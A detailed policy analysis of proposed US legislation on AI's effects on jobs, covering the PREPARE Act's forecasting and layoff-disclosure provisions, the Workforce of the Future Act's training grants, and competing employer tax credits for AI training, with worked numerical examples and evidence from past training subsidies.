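NIST, the federal agency that develops technical standards, would run at least one competition for tests of how well AI can automate or assist with the tasks in a job. Entrants might submit a set of real bookkeeping tasks, for example, with a method for grading an AI system's work. NIST would have to consider two common faults in such tests. The answers may have been in a model's training data, or the test may be so easy that most models soon get nearly full marks and their scores no longer show which is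 better. NIST could also give grants to maintain a test after the competition ends. Maintainers could then keep replacing old tasks, which would help with both problems.

Nobody could tell from a high score alone how many bookkeepers will lose their jobs, because employers may adopt the technology slowly, customers may prefer a person, or cheaper bookkeeping may bring in more business. The bill therefore treats the tests as one input to forecasts.

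The NSF, which funds scientific research, would run a recurring contest for those forecasts. Competitors would predict figures such as the share of firms using generative AI or the change in an occupation's employment, and the NSF would score the predictions at least every six months. It could also reward persuasive explanations. Prizes would be open to US citizens, permanent residents and US-based companies, but not to federal employees who make forecasts as part of their jobs. Because the questions would cover only the near future, the NSF could learn fairly quickly which forecasters are accurate.

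### The layoff notice

The bill would add a requirement to the WARN Act. If AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff that already requires notice, the employer would have to say so in the notice and describe the type of AI and its use. The employer would also have to estimate the percentage of job losses attributable to AI and list any steps it took to retrain staff before laying them off.

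Suppose the retailer from the earlier example makes its 100 layoffs at a site with 250 full-time workers, where other support agents keep their jobs. That is 40% of the full-time staff, so it counts as a mass layoff. The retailer's AI system now answers many customers' questions, but sales have also fallen. In its notice, the retailer might attribute 60% of the layoffs to AI. That would be more informative than the Clarity Act's report, in which the retailer would have to count all 100 layoffs as "substantially due" to AI or leave them all out.

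But the retailer would estimate the 60% itself, and would only have to do so in good faith. The Labor Department would have 300 days after enactment to issue guidance on how to decide whether AI was a substantial factor and calculate the percentage. The requirement would take effect a year after enactment, so employers might have only 65 days to study the guidance. Rogers points out that there is no agreed definition for linking a business decision to a particular act of automation. She therefore expects even honest employers to interpret "substantial factor" very differently, and she doubts that the notices could be combined into a reliable national picture.

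She recommends that the guidance refer employers to standard lists of occupations and to O*NET, a federal database of the tasks and skills in each one. This would make the notices easier to compare, because everyone could see which jobs and tasks they covered. But it wouldn't help the retailer decide between 60% and 30%, because nobody knows how many agents the retailer would have kept if it had never bought the system.

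The wording also appears to leave out the clearest cases of automation. The new statement applies to a "mass layoff", which the WARN Act defines as a cut that doesn't result from a plant closing. Closing a unit within a site can count as a plant closing, so a retailer that replaced its whole support department with AI might have to give notice but not have to mention AI. If the retailer instead kept 15 of the department's 100 people, at a site with 250 full-time workers, it would have to include the statement, because its 85 layoffs would be just over a third of the site's staff. The sponsors could fix this by adding the words "plant closing".

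All the gaps in the WARN Act would remain, so the retailer's 300 unfilled posts would still not appear in a notice. Employers also wouldn't have to send the Labor Department a copy, so a national count would require someone to gather the notices from the states. New York already asks a similar question on its own layoff notices, and its results are the best available evidence of whether employers answer.

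### Forecasts that the government would have to grade

BLS publishes a single number for each occupation's projected employment ten years ahead, so a college or a job seeker can't tell how confident to be in it. The PREPARE Act would require ranges instead. Within 240 days, the Labor Department would choose at least 15 occupations that AI may affect. Six months later, and every year after that, it would publish a range for employment in each of them 2, 4 and 8 years ahead. BLS could make the forecasts, or the Secretary of Labor could assign them to another body, such as the research hub.

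Each range would normally run from the 20th to the 80th percentile. A forecaster who gives a range of 180,000 to 210,000 jobs sees a 20% chance of fewer than 180,000, a 20% chance of more than 210,000, and a 60% chance of a number in between.

The department would then have to publish a grade for each forecast using a *proper scoring rule*, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some obvious grading methods lack this property. For example, if the department only counted how often the outcome fell inside the forecast range, a forecaster could predict between zero and ten million paralegals every time and never be wrong.

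The bill doesn't specify which proper scoring rule to use. The interval score is one that suits ranges. It is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, so lower scores are better. For a 20th-to-80th percentile range, the penalty is five times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range.

| Forecast | Score if the outcome is 195,000 jobs | Score if the outcome is 170,000 jobs |
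|---|---|---|
| 180,000 to 210,000 | 30,000 (width only) | 80,000 (30,000 + 5 × 10,000) |
| 160,000 to 220,000 | 60,000 (width only) | 60,000 (width only) |

The narrow forecast does better than the wide one if employment ends up at 195,000, but worse if it ends up at 170,000. The two tie at 174,000 and 216,000, which are each 6,000 jobs outside the narrow range. So a narrow range is the better choice only if the forecaster has good reason to expect the outcome to be in or near it.

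Because of the multiplier of five, forecasters can expect the best score by reporting the range they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster considers lowering the bottom of the range by one job. This always adds one point to the score, but it removes five points if employment turns out to be below the old bottom. The change is therefore worthwhile if the chance of that outcome is more than one in five. The forecaster should keep lowering the bottom until the chance of a lower outcome is 20%, which is the probability the bill specifies. The same reasoning applies to the top.

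The department would also have to report on *calibration*, or whether outcomes fall inside the ranges as often as they should. For 15 forecasts, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect about nine outcomes inside the range and six outside. Politicians and journalists might mistake six misses for failure. Nine hits wouldn't be strong evidence of skill, though, because the outcomes are connected. If AI improves faster than the forecaster expects, employment could fall below the range in most of the 15 occupations at once.

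The forecaster would have to publish at least one benchmark forecast alongside each of its own, to show whether its forecasts are worth having. The benchmark could extend the recent trend or come from a language model. If BLS's forecasts were no more accurate than the trend, readers would know not to rely on them. But forecasters would choose their own benchmarks and could pick ones that are easy to beat.

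If the department scored forecasts in numbers of jobs, a small percentage error for an occupation of two million people could outweigh a very large one for an occupation of 50,000. The bill allows forecast ranges in percentages if the Secretary approves them, which would solve this problem.

These forecasts largely avoid Mittal and Manning's doubt about attribution, because the department can grade them by counting how many people work in an occupation, without deciding why the number changed. But the forecasts must leave out future shocks unrelated to AI, such as recessions, wars and pandemics, and if one distorts the results, the Secretary must try to adjust the grades. After a recession, that would mean estimating how many jobs were lost because of the recession and how many because of AI. A Secretary could also blame the shock for inaccurate forecasts, though the department would have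 to publish its explanation.

The bill's timetable is slow. If the President signed it on the last day of this Congress, 3 January 2027, the first forecasts would be due at the end of February 2028. The department would have to report on how well the forecasting is going by January 2031, when at most one batch of two-year forecasts would be ready to grade. The duty to make forecasts would end in January 2032, and the duty to grade them in January 2037. The first eight-year forecasts would run to February 2036, so there might just be time to grade them. The second batch would run to February 2037, a month too late. Unless the department worked ahead of its deadlines, it would never have to grade most of its eight-year forecasts.

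Rogers's more basic objection is that an occupation's employment can look stable long after AI has changed what its workers do all day. She recommends that BLS also study tasks and skills. She thinks the $18 million is too little to speed up BLS's forecasting much and should be "a floor". It comes to $3.6 million a year, or $240,000 for each of 15 occupations. That seems enough for a careful forecast from existing data, but too little if Congress also wants regular new surveys of the tasks Rogers recommends studying.

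### From better data to help for workers

States and local workforce boards keep lists of in-demand industries and occupations, which help determine what training federal money pays for. Under the PREPARE Act, they would have to "consider" the new forecasts when updating these lists, but they wouldn't have to follow them. The duty would begin within a year of enactment, about two months before the first forecasts were due.

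Rogers explains that a wrong forecast for an occupation could lead the government to pay for someone to train for work that isn't there. A forecast with a wide range would at least show officials the risk, provided they didn't reduce the range to a single number in the middle.

The forecasts also seem to be national, because the bill doesn't ask for any by state or city. Clark (2026), who runs EmployIndy, the workforce board for Indianapolis, stresses in *Written Testimony of Ken Clark* how much AI's effects will vary by place and industry. Census Bureau figures in Rogers' testimony support him. In February 2026, 28.8% of firms in Massachusetts were using AI, compared with 11.1% in Arkansas. A workforce board in Arkansas might reasonably expect local jobs to change later than the national forecast suggests, but it would have to guess how much later.

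The bill would pay for a study of how a Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program might work, but it wouldn't give any new help to workers who lost their jobs to AI. The study would draw on the record of trade adjustment assistance, the program for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. It would mainly examine who should qualify. It would also cover what evidence to require, whether people should apply individually or as a group, and whether officials could give preliminary approval while they check the facts. Other topics include whether the Labor Department could use AI to help decide cases, the cost, the kinds of help that work, and whether to start with randomized pilots.

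The government would have to publish the study within two years. To create a program after that, Congress would still have to pass another law and provide the money, so the study does little to address Mittal and Manning's worry about speed. It's also not obvious that a separate program is a good idea, since WIOA already covers dislocated workers regardless of what caused the layoff. A program only for people displaced by AI would have to exclude people displaced by something else, and officials would have as much trouble deciding whether AI caused a layoff as employers do when writing layoff notices.

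### The July 2026 hearing

Banks chairs the Senate subcommittee that held the hearing on 29 July 2026. The Senate HELP Committee's *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* (2026) lists five witnesses: Clark, Rogers, Palagashvili, Heck and Jonathan Liebert, who heads the Better Business Bureau of Southern Colorado. All five supported the bill or called it a step forward. None came from a union, an AI company or a large employer, so the senators didn't hear from the people who would have to write the layoff notices or decide whether to share data.

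Hassan told the witnesses that the bill would make companies publicly disclose when they fire people in mass layoffs in order to replace them with AI. Her description overstates the requirement, which is for a good-faith estimate that goes to workers and officials. In Rev's transcript, Liebert agreed that transparency would help, because schools and employers could design better retraining if they knew which jobs were disappearing. Nobody asked how an employer would work out the percentage.

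Most witnesses expected AI to change jobs more than it eliminated them. Clark worried most about people losing the early jobs in which they learn a profession. Heck described a related problem. A customer service agent who spends the day supervising a chatbot instead of taking difficult calls may not learn the skills that used to lead to a job in sales or management. The agent would still have a job, so there would be no layoff notice, and the forecasts would still count the agent as employed. The new survey questions on tasks and skills might pick up part of this change.

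Palagashvili argued the bill also overlooks people who leave companies to work for themselves. She counted new business applications that showed no sign of plans to hire. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, these applications rose 26.8% in sectors with high AI exposure, such as finance and professional services, and fell 0.4% in construction and wholesale trade. She doesn't claim AI caused the difference. Payroll data would show a lawyer who left a firm to practice alone as a lost job, so she wants the Census Bureau to publish a regular count of new businesses that are unlikely to have employees.

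Palagashvili and Rogers both wanted the government to make more use of the wage records employers already send states every quarter for unemployment insurance. These records cover nearly all employers and show who works where and for how much. Most states don't record occupations, though, so the records can't show whether a bank is cutting tellers or programmers. Palagashvili wanted occupational detail in the federal statistics based on these records. Rogers warned that states define and code their data differently, and that making the data comparable would take federal money and technical help. The PREPARE Act has $3 million for common data standards, which doesn't look like much for 50 states.

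Palagashvili would also bring NIST and the NSF into the research hub and have the hub publish a single annual report on AI and work, because each agency holds only part of the information. This might cost less than any other suggestion made at the hearing.

### The same provisions in the Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Four other House members, two from each party, joined them. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the draft as a way to get feedback before formally introducing a bill.

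The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) copies the PREPARE Act almost word for word. It has the same layoff statement, survey questions, voluntary data program, prizes and forecasts, and the same $53.5 million for the same years. It adds a report on policy options, due within 18 months, in which the research hub would review unemployment insurance, benefits that follow workers between jobs, wage insurance and the tax code. That report overlaps with the work of the commission that Warner and Rounds proposed.

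The two texts define AI differently. The PREPARE Act uses a definition from a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. The draft has a longer list, which includes any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". That could cover fairly ordinary office software, so employers might have to mention AI in more layoff notices.

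Copying the provisions into a larger bill also introduced mistakes. The PREPARE Act counts the time for the layoff statement from the day it becomes law. The draft counts from the enactment of "this Act", but that phrase would be inserted into the WARN Act, so read literally it refers to the WARN Act's enactment in 1988. The draft would also require states to consider forecasts from its subtitle on labor market data, but the occupation forecasts are in the next subtitle, on worker protections. Congressional lawyers would probably catch both errors before a vote.

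The rest of the draft may be a bigger obstacle for the workforce provisions. The draft would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that many observers didn't expect the draft to get out of committee because some companies and members of Congress opposed it. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, which covers audits and transparency reports for large AI developers, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The workforce provisions stayed in the draft.

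The PREPARE Act was still in the Senate committee at the start of August, and senators had until 12 August to send written questions to the July witnesses. The bill has no House companion, so if the Senate passed it, the House would have to take up that bill or revive the matching part of Obernolte and Trahan's draft.

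## The Workforce of the Future Act: federal reports and education grants

The PREPARE Act would fund a study of how to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, while the Workforce of the Future Act would pay for some help directly. It would provide $250 million in grants for training and technology education, nearly five times the money in the PREPARE Act. Lisa Blunt Rochester, Mazie Hirono and Adam Schiff introduced the Senate version (S. 3319) on 3 December 2025. Emanuel Cleaver introduced the House version (H.R. 6621), which has the same provisions, on 11 December with four other Democrats: LaMonica McIver, John Larson, Dan Goldman and Eleanor Holmes Norton.

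The bill authorizes the grants only for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, and limits the training to people in industries and occupations named in a report that nobody has written yet. Its sponsors would have to fix these timing problems before the bill could do much.

### A report from three departments

The Secretaries of Labor, Commerce and Education would write the report together. They would have to send Congress an interim version six months after the bill became law, a final version after a year, and an update within three years of the final version. The U.S. Senate text lists twelve things that every version must cover, so the departments would have only six months to cover them all in the interim version.

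The most important item is a list of the industries and occupations in which AI use will grow most, with a judgment on how far AI will help those workers or displace them. The report must also cover:

- which groups of workers have the most to gain and which are most vulnerable to displacement, by race, gender, age, income, disability and region
- how AI will affect the quality of jobs in the listed industries and occupations
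- what skills people will need over the coming decades, compared with what they have now
- what data researchers need, and how much of it belongs to private companies
- recommendations, including how employers should involve workers in decisions about AI and how to make up for lost earnings.

The departments would have to consult schools, unions, large and small companies, think tanks, the National Academies and several White House offices. Six months is a short time for that much consultation, and the bill authorizes no money for the report.

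It also doesn't specify how many industries count as having the "most" growth, so the departments could list five or fifty. An industry can also have high growth in AI use while still using little of it. Dental offices that are just starting to use AI might show more growth than software firms that already use it for most of their work.

The PREPARE Act would require forecasts to be given as ranges and later graded. The Workforce of the Future Act would only require the departments to reassess their findings in the update. If both bills became law on the same day, the departments couldn't use the PREPARE Act's forecasts in their final report, because the first ones would be due about two months after it.

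### $160 million for schools and teachers

The Education Department could keep up to 2.5% of its $160 million for evaluation, technical advice and sharing results. It would split the rest evenly between school programs and teacher recruitment and development, which leaves at least $78 million for each. (Nextgov describes the whole $160 million as money for teachers.)

To get a school program grant, an applicant would need a plan to give every high school student it serves access to technology education within five years, and to prepare younger children for it from pre-kindergarten onward. Recipients would have to spend the grant on training teachers, learning materials, support for underrepresented students and regular contact with employers about the curriculum, among other things, and could spend no more than 15% on equipment. The teacher grants are more flexible and could be used, for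 example, to repay the student loans of people who agree to teach technology.

The bill's definition of technology covers mostly ordinary computer science. It lists AI alongside many other subjects, including programming, databases, computer graphics and quantum computing. To justify the grants, the bill cites a projection that technology occupations will grow by 377,500 jobs a year between 2022 and 2032. The sponsors copied that figure from the 2024 version of the bill, and it may no longer be accurate. "GPTs are GPTs", a paper on AI exposure that Manning co-wrote, found that jobs that rely on programming skills tend to be more exposed to language models.

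The sum is also small for a national school program, at about $3 per public school student. A child who started pre-kindergarten under one of these grants wouldn't finish high school until the 2040s, so nearly two thirds of the bill's money would do little for people whose jobs are at risk now.

### $90 million for workers

The Labor Department would award the other $90 million. State education agencies, school districts, tribal schools, community and technical colleges, universities, unions and state workforce agencies could apply for either program, alone or jointly. Employers, for-profit colleges and local workforce boards are not listed as eligible. The boards' omission is surprising because they already handle most WIOA training money. EmployIndy, a local board whose chief executive, Ken Clark, testified at the July hearing, couldn't apply in its own right.

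The Labor Department would have to give priority to unions that represent workers in the listed industries or occupations, and to joint applications that include such a union. A community college would therefore have good reason to find a union partner. That may be hard in office work, because only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and the retailer's support agents may well not have one.

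Trainees would need a high school diploma or its equivalent. They would also have to meet one of two conditions:

- They work in an industry or occupation on the report's list, and the growth in AI use is likely to have a significant impact on workers' job opportunities or wages.
- They lost a job in a listed industry or occupation involuntarily, no earlier than a year before the bill became law, and they are eligible for unemployment insurance.

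Workers wouldn't have to prove that AI caused their layoffs. If the report lists customer service, the retailer's 100 laid-off agents could qualify even if falling sales caused the layoffs. This is a sensible way around the attribution problem for individual workers, but it makes eligibility depend on what the departments list. If they list the whole retail industry, the retailer's truck drivers would qualify too, whereas listing only customer service agents would exclude the drivers but include agents at banks and airlines.

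GovAI also doubts whether anyone can reliably identify "workers likely to be displaced". The bill uses growth in AI use as a proxy, which isn't a very good measure of displacement. Hospitals might quickly adopt AI for writing up notes and still hire more nurses. The bill also doesn't require the impact on jobs or wages to be negative. In *Representatives Cleaver, Lee Introduce Bill to Prepare Workers and Next Generation*, Rep. Emanuel Cleaver's office (2024) said the earlier version's training money was for workers in industries projected to see displacement, but that version also relied on growth in AI use.

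Some people who seem to need the training would miss out. A recent graduate who can't find a first job has never worked in a listed industry. Freelancers usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so a self-employed voice actor who lost work to synthetic voices would struggle to qualify.

The training would have to help people get or keep "high-skill, high-wage jobs in in-demand sectors", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A laid-off agent probably couldn't use it to become a home health aide, because those jobs are plentiful but badly paid. The bill doesn't mention living costs during a course. The $90 million is about 8% of what states received for dislocated workers in fiscal year 2024, and it would have to cover grants lasting three to five years. At $5,000 a person, it would pay to train at most 18,000 people.

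### Outside evaluations

Both departments would have to arrange for outsiders to evaluate the grants and assess whether the funded activities could expand. That is close to Mittal and Manning's question about scale, which few provisions in the other bills address so directly. Evaluators of the Labor Department's grants would also examine whether involving workers in designing a course makes it more relevant, helps more people finish it and leads to more jobs.

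Organizations that receive these grants would have to report the same measures as WIOA programs, including how many trainees have jobs in the second and fourth quarters after they leave and how much they earn. Officials could then compare the new courses with existing ones. But the bill doesn't require a comparison with similar people who received no training, and without one an evaluator can't tell how many trainees would have found work anyway. The Labor Department could set aside at most $2.25 million for all its evaluation, advice and publicity.

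Within five years of the first grant, the two departments would have to send Congress a recommendation on "how to expand" the programs, but the bill doesn't require them to address whether the programs should be expanded. They would base the recommendation on reports that grant recipients file twice a year about how they use the money and how many people they serve, rather than on the evaluations. The departments could therefore recommend expanding a course that had enrolled thousands of people even if very few of them found work through it.

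### Money for a year that has ended

The bill's timetable was tight. Even if the President had signed it on 3 December 2025, the day Blunt Rochester introduced it, the interim report would not have been due until 3 June 2026. That would have left less than four months of the fiscal year to invite applications, choose between them and award the grants. The final report would have been due two months after the fiscal year ended. If the bill had become law in April, even the interim report could have come too late.

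The Labor Department could have awarded grants before the report was ready and told recipients to wait before enrolling anyone. But recipients would have had to design courses without the list that determines whom they were for, and the department couldn't have applied the union priority, which depends on the same list. The school grants would have been easier to start early, because the Education Secretary only has to "consider" the report. In *Reps. McIver, Cleaver Reintroduce Bill to Protect and Prepare Workers* (Rep. LaMonica McIver's office, 2025), McIver and Cleaver promise "immediate support and training" for people who lose their jobs, but that help could hardly have been immediate.

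If Congress passed the bill unchanged now, the three departments would still have to write the report. Both grant programs would exist in law, but without authorization for future years. Congress could fund them anyway, as it does with WIOA's expired programs. House rules allow members to object to unauthorized spending, although the House often waives those rules. The bill would most likely lead to a report but no grants.

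The sponsors would do better to authorize the money over several years than just to change "2026" to "2027". If the President signed the bill on 3 January 2027, the interim report would be due on 3 July, less than three months before fiscal year 2027 ended. The sponsors could also let the Labor Department start with a provisional list based on existing estimates of AI exposure.

The delay would cause trouble for laid-off workers too. Suppose one of the retailer's agents lost her job in June 2026 and the bill became law in January 2027. Her layoff would fall within the one-year limit. But most states pay unemployment benefits for no more than 26 weeks, so hers would run out around December, and nobody would know until the following summer whether her occupation was on the list. She could still qualify if "eligible for unemployment insurance" means eligible when she lost her job, but not if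 it means eligible when she enrolls, and the bill doesn't specify which.

### Earlier versions

The U.S. Congress' *Workforce of the Future Act of 2024* (2024) takes much of its report section from the U.S. Congress' *Jobs of the Future Act of 2023* (2023), which had sponsors from both parties and no grants. One of the 2023 bill's two Republican sponsors, Lori Chavez-DeRemer of Oregon, became President Trump's Labor Secretary in 2025. Laphonza Butler, the California Democrat whose seat Schiff now holds, added the grants in the 2024 bill.

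| | 2023 bill | 2024 bill | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Soto (D), Chavez-DeRemer (R), Blunt Rochester (D), Garbarino (R) | Senate: Butler, Hirono (both D). House: Cleaver, Lee (both D) | Senate: Blunt Rochester, Hirono, Schiff (all D). House: Cleaver (D) |
| Who writes the report | Labor Department, NSF | Labor Department, NSF, Education Department | Labor, Commerce and Education Departments |
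| Interim and final reports due | Both after 1 year | 1 year and 2 years | 6 months and 1 year |
| Update due | None | Within 5 years of the final report | Within 3 years of the final report |
| Grants | None | $160 million and $90 million | $160 million and $90 million |
| Years covered by the money | None | Fiscal years 2025 to 2029 | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Who can get training | Not applicable | People working in listed industries or occupations | The same, plus some who have lost jobs there |
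| Priority for unions | Not applicable | No | Yes |

The 2024 bill had slower reports but five years of funding, so the Labor Department could have read the report before awarding grants and staggered the awards. Blunt Rochester and her colleagues improved the bill by speeding up the report and including people who had already lost their jobs, but cutting the funding to one year undid much of the benefit.

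No Republican sponsored the bill after Butler added the grants. The report alone might still appeal to some Republicans, but those who want better data on AI and jobs can now support the PREPARE Act instead.

### The sponsors' case and the bill's status

Sen. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a former labor secretary of Delaware, says AI is already "contributing to layoffs and occupational changes". Schiff wants to train workers before AI displaces them. *Workforce of the Future Act*, a one-page summary from her office, adds that the United States risks losing its lead over China if it doesn't train enough people in advanced technology. It also mentions recent graduates who can't find work, though the training grants would mostly leave them out.

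The summary overstates the result of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in saying it found that AI will be able to replace nearly 12% of the workforce. The study estimated the share of wages tied to skills that AI could technically perform, which is a measure of AI exposure, not job losses.

The bill has an unusual mix of supporters, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the main association of human resources managers. It is easy for companies to support because it wouldn't require AI developers or employers to report or pay for anything.

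By mid-2026, ten House members, all Democrats, had signed on to the Workforce of the Future Act, and no committee in either chamber had held a hearing on it. The Education Department would run the bill's school grants, but President Trump signed an order in March 2025 to begin closing the department. At the July hearing on the PREPARE Act, John Hickenlooper said he was working on a separate training bill, Roll Call reports. It would support regional partnerships of educators and employers that offer credentials and apprenticeships. He is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that held the hearing, so his bill could draw support away from Blunt Rochester's.

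## The AI Workforce Training Act: a tax credit for employers

Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the *AI Workforce Training Act* (H.R. 7576) on 13 February 2026. The bill would let employers choose the AI training and claim a tax credit for 30% of its cost, up to $2,500 a year for each employee trained. The limit would rise with inflation, and the credit has no end date. The Workforce of the Future Act would instead send training money through unions, colleges and public agencies.

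### What an employer could claim for

The bill lists the spending that qualifies:

- expenses required to enroll an employee in an "accredited" AI program or to attend one, including workshops, certificate programs and courses on subjects such as prompt engineering (writing instructions for a language model), data literacy and AI ethics
- the employee's wages during the course
- any expenses related to developing or providing in-house AI training.

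The bill doesn't define "accredited" or name an accrediting body. Colleges have recognized accreditors, but half-day workshops on prompt engineering usually don't. The Treasury would have to define the term in regulations. If it accepted only college courses, most of the workshops the bill mentions wouldn't qualify, but if it accepted any certificate, a software company could accredit courses on its own products. The definition may not matter much in practice, because in-house training doesn't need accreditation and an employer could bring the same instructor into its own office.

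Georgia has a stricter tax credit for retraining. The state law, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the Technical College System of Georgia to approve the training and excludes most courses on mass-produced office software such as word processors and spreadsheets. H.R. 7576 has no such exclusion and doesn't define artificial intelligence, so training on the AI features of a word processor could qualify.

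Two other provisions are ambiguous. The wage item covers courses "described in paragraph (1)", which is the whole list, so it seems to include wages during in-house training, though the sponsors may have meant only the accredited programs. The other provision caps the company's total credit at $2,500 "for each employee" trained. On a literal reading, a company that gave 500 people a cheap course would have a total limit of $1.25 million, and could use the unused part of that limit to claim $15,000 for one data scientist's $50,000 degree. The press release describes a limit per employee, which would allow $2,500 for the degree.

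### What the credit is worth

An employer reaches the limit when it spends about $8,333 on one person, since 30% of that is $2,500. The credit is worth somewhat less than it looks, because companies can already deduct training costs from their taxable profits, and the bill bars them from deducting the part that the credit covers. For a company that pays the 21% federal rate, the sums are:

| | Without the credit | With the credit |
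|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | $8,333 | $8,333 |
| Tax credit | $0 | $2,500 |
| Spending it can still deduct | $8,333 | $5,833 |
| Tax saved by the deduction | $1,750 | $1,225 |
| **Cost after tax** | **$6,583** | **$4,608** |

The company loses $525 of tax savings on the deduction, so its net gain is $1,975.

Most training costs far less than $8,333 per employee. Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples puts its 500 support staff through a two-day in-house course. Each employee earns $320 over the two days, and the trainers and materials cost $180 per person, so the retailer spends $250,000. Its credit would be $75,000, or $59,250 after the lost deduction. If the Treasury decided that wages during in-house training don't count, the credit would drop from $75,000 to $27,000, before the lost deduction.

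Because wages count toward the credit and the bill has no pay ceiling, the credit is worth more for highly paid staff. An hour of class time earns the employer $30 for an engineer paid $100 an hour and $6 for a clerk paid $20 an hour. With full-time study, the engineer's wages alone would reach the limit in just over two weeks, while the clerk's would take more than ten.

A company that owes no income tax would get nothing at first, because the credit would be part of the general business credit, which can reduce a company's income tax but doesn't pay out cash. Companies can usually carry unused amounts back one year or forward up to 20, so a start-up that loses money for five years might wait that long for its $2,500. Nonprofit hospitals and public schools, which mostly pay no income tax, would get no benefit. The credit would also help employers less in a recession, when layoffs rise and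 profits fall.

### Paying for training that would happen anyway

The tax credit in H.R. 7576 applies from the first dollar an employer spends on training. If the retailer already spends $250,000 a year on AI courses, it can collect $75,000 a year without training anyone else. If the credit then leads it to spend $300,000, the government pays $90,000 in credits for $50,000 of extra training.

The start date makes this worse because the credit applies to tax years that begin after 31 December 2025. If the bill became law on 3 January 2027, most companies could claim the credit for training they had finished in 2026, when it would be too late for the money to change their decisions about that training.

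Two months earlier, Mark Warner and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, had proposed a credit with a baseline. The U.S. Congress' *Investing in American Workers Act* (2025) would give a company 20% of the amount by which its training spending exceeded its average over the previous three years, adjusted for inflation. The bill isn't on GovAI's list, presumably because its text never mentions AI, but *Warner, Krishnamoorthi Introduce Legislation to Help Workers Adapt to AI-Driven Economy*, from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2025), presents it as a response to AI and automation. Warner complains that the tax code rewards companies much more for investing in machines and software than for investing in people. He modeled the credit on the research and development credit.

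| | AI Workforce Training Act | Investing in American Workers Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 30% of all qualifying spending | 20% of spending above the three-year average |
| Limit | $2,500 per employee per year | None per employee |
| Subject | AI | Any, if it leads to a recognized credential |
| Pay ceiling for trainees | None | About $96,000 |
| Travel and hotels | Possibly, if required to attend | Excluded |
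| Employers with little or no income tax | Must wait, or get nothing | Small firms and nonprofits can use it against payroll tax |
| Start | Tax years from 2026 | Tax years after the bill becomes law |

Suppose the retailer has spent an average of $250,000 a year on training that qualifies under both bills. If it spends $250,000 again, Warner's credit pays nothing. If it spends $350,000, Warner's credit pays $20,000 and H.R. 7576 pays $105,000.

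But the incentive weakens as the baseline rises. If the retailer keeps spending $350,000 a year, its three-year average rises to that level. The credit falls from $20,000 in the first year to about $13,300 in the second, $6,700 in the third, and zero in the fourth.

The bill also has an odd rule that gives companies a credit for 10% of all their spending on qualifying training if they spent nothing on it in at least one of the previous three years. A company starting its first program therefore gets half the rate of one expanding an existing program, even though it is presumably the one lawmakers most want to persuade. A company with a steady $250,000 training budget gets nothing, but if it canceled training for a year and then resumed at the same level, it would get $25,000 in each of the next three years.

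A baseline also can't separate growth caused by the credit from growth that would have happened anyway. This matters for AI because many companies are adopting it and would probably train more people even without a credit. Capitol Beat, a Georgia news service, reports on an audit of that state's research credit, which pays 10% of the yearly increase in a company's research spending. The auditors concluded that the credit had raised research spending by only 5%.

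### How much extra training subsidies buy

England tested a much more generous subsidy in the early 2000s. Its Employer Training Pilots offered free or subsidized courses to staff without a basic school-leaving qualification and compensated employers for paid time off. *The Impact of the Employer Training Pilots on the Take-up of Training* (Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues, 2005) compared changes in training in the pilot areas with changes in similar areas. About 4% of eligible employers in the first areas had joined after a year, but the pilots raised the share of employers providing this kind of training by only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points.

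Only about 10–15% of the subsidized training would not have happened without the subsidy, though the true share could be anywhere from zero to 35%. The published version, *Providing Employers with Incentives to Train Low-Skilled Workers* (Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues, 2011), found no statistically significant effect on training in the first three years. Employers and trainees liked the scheme, and the government rolled out a national version.

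If 10–15% of the training under H.R. 7576 would not have happened without the credit, the government would pay $2 to $3 in credits for each additional dollar of training. The share could be higher, because AI courses are newer than basic-skills courses and fewer companies already run them. It could also be lower, because 30% off gives employers less reason to add training than a free course does.

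A Dutch tax break is closer to the bill in form. From 1998, employers in the Netherlands could deduct an extra 40% of the cost of training workers aged 40 or over, which cut the cost by 14% at the tax rate of the time. *Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training* (Leuven and Oosterbeek, 2000) used a 1999 survey to compare workers on either side of the age cutoff. In the year before the survey, 55% of 41-year-olds had taken a course, compared with 38% of 39-year-olds.

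Leuven and Oosterbeek also looked at survey data from 1994, before the tax break, and found that most of the gap came from less training among workers just under 40. They found no significant increase among those over 40. Employers seemed to be delaying courses until workers reached the right age, or sending older colleagues instead, and the 2004 journal version attributes the gap mainly to delay. The comparison of 39- and 41-year-olds rests on only 204 people, and the survey came less than two years after the law changed, so some of the delayed training may have happened later. Still, employers could make similar switches under H.R. 7576, which has no age cutoff but pays only for AI training. An employer could replace a bookkeeping course with an AI course, or add an AI module to the bookkeeping course and claim the credit for the whole course.

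Portugal got far better results from grants. A program partly funded by the European Union paid 30–80% of training costs, with an average grant of about €30,000. Martins (2021), in *Employee Training and Firm Performance*, followed 9,386 companies that applied between 2007 and 2011 and compared grant winners with rejected applicants. Training hours and spending more than doubled among the winners, and at least 74% of the grant money went into extra training. Sales, employment and productivity also rose, typically by around 10%.

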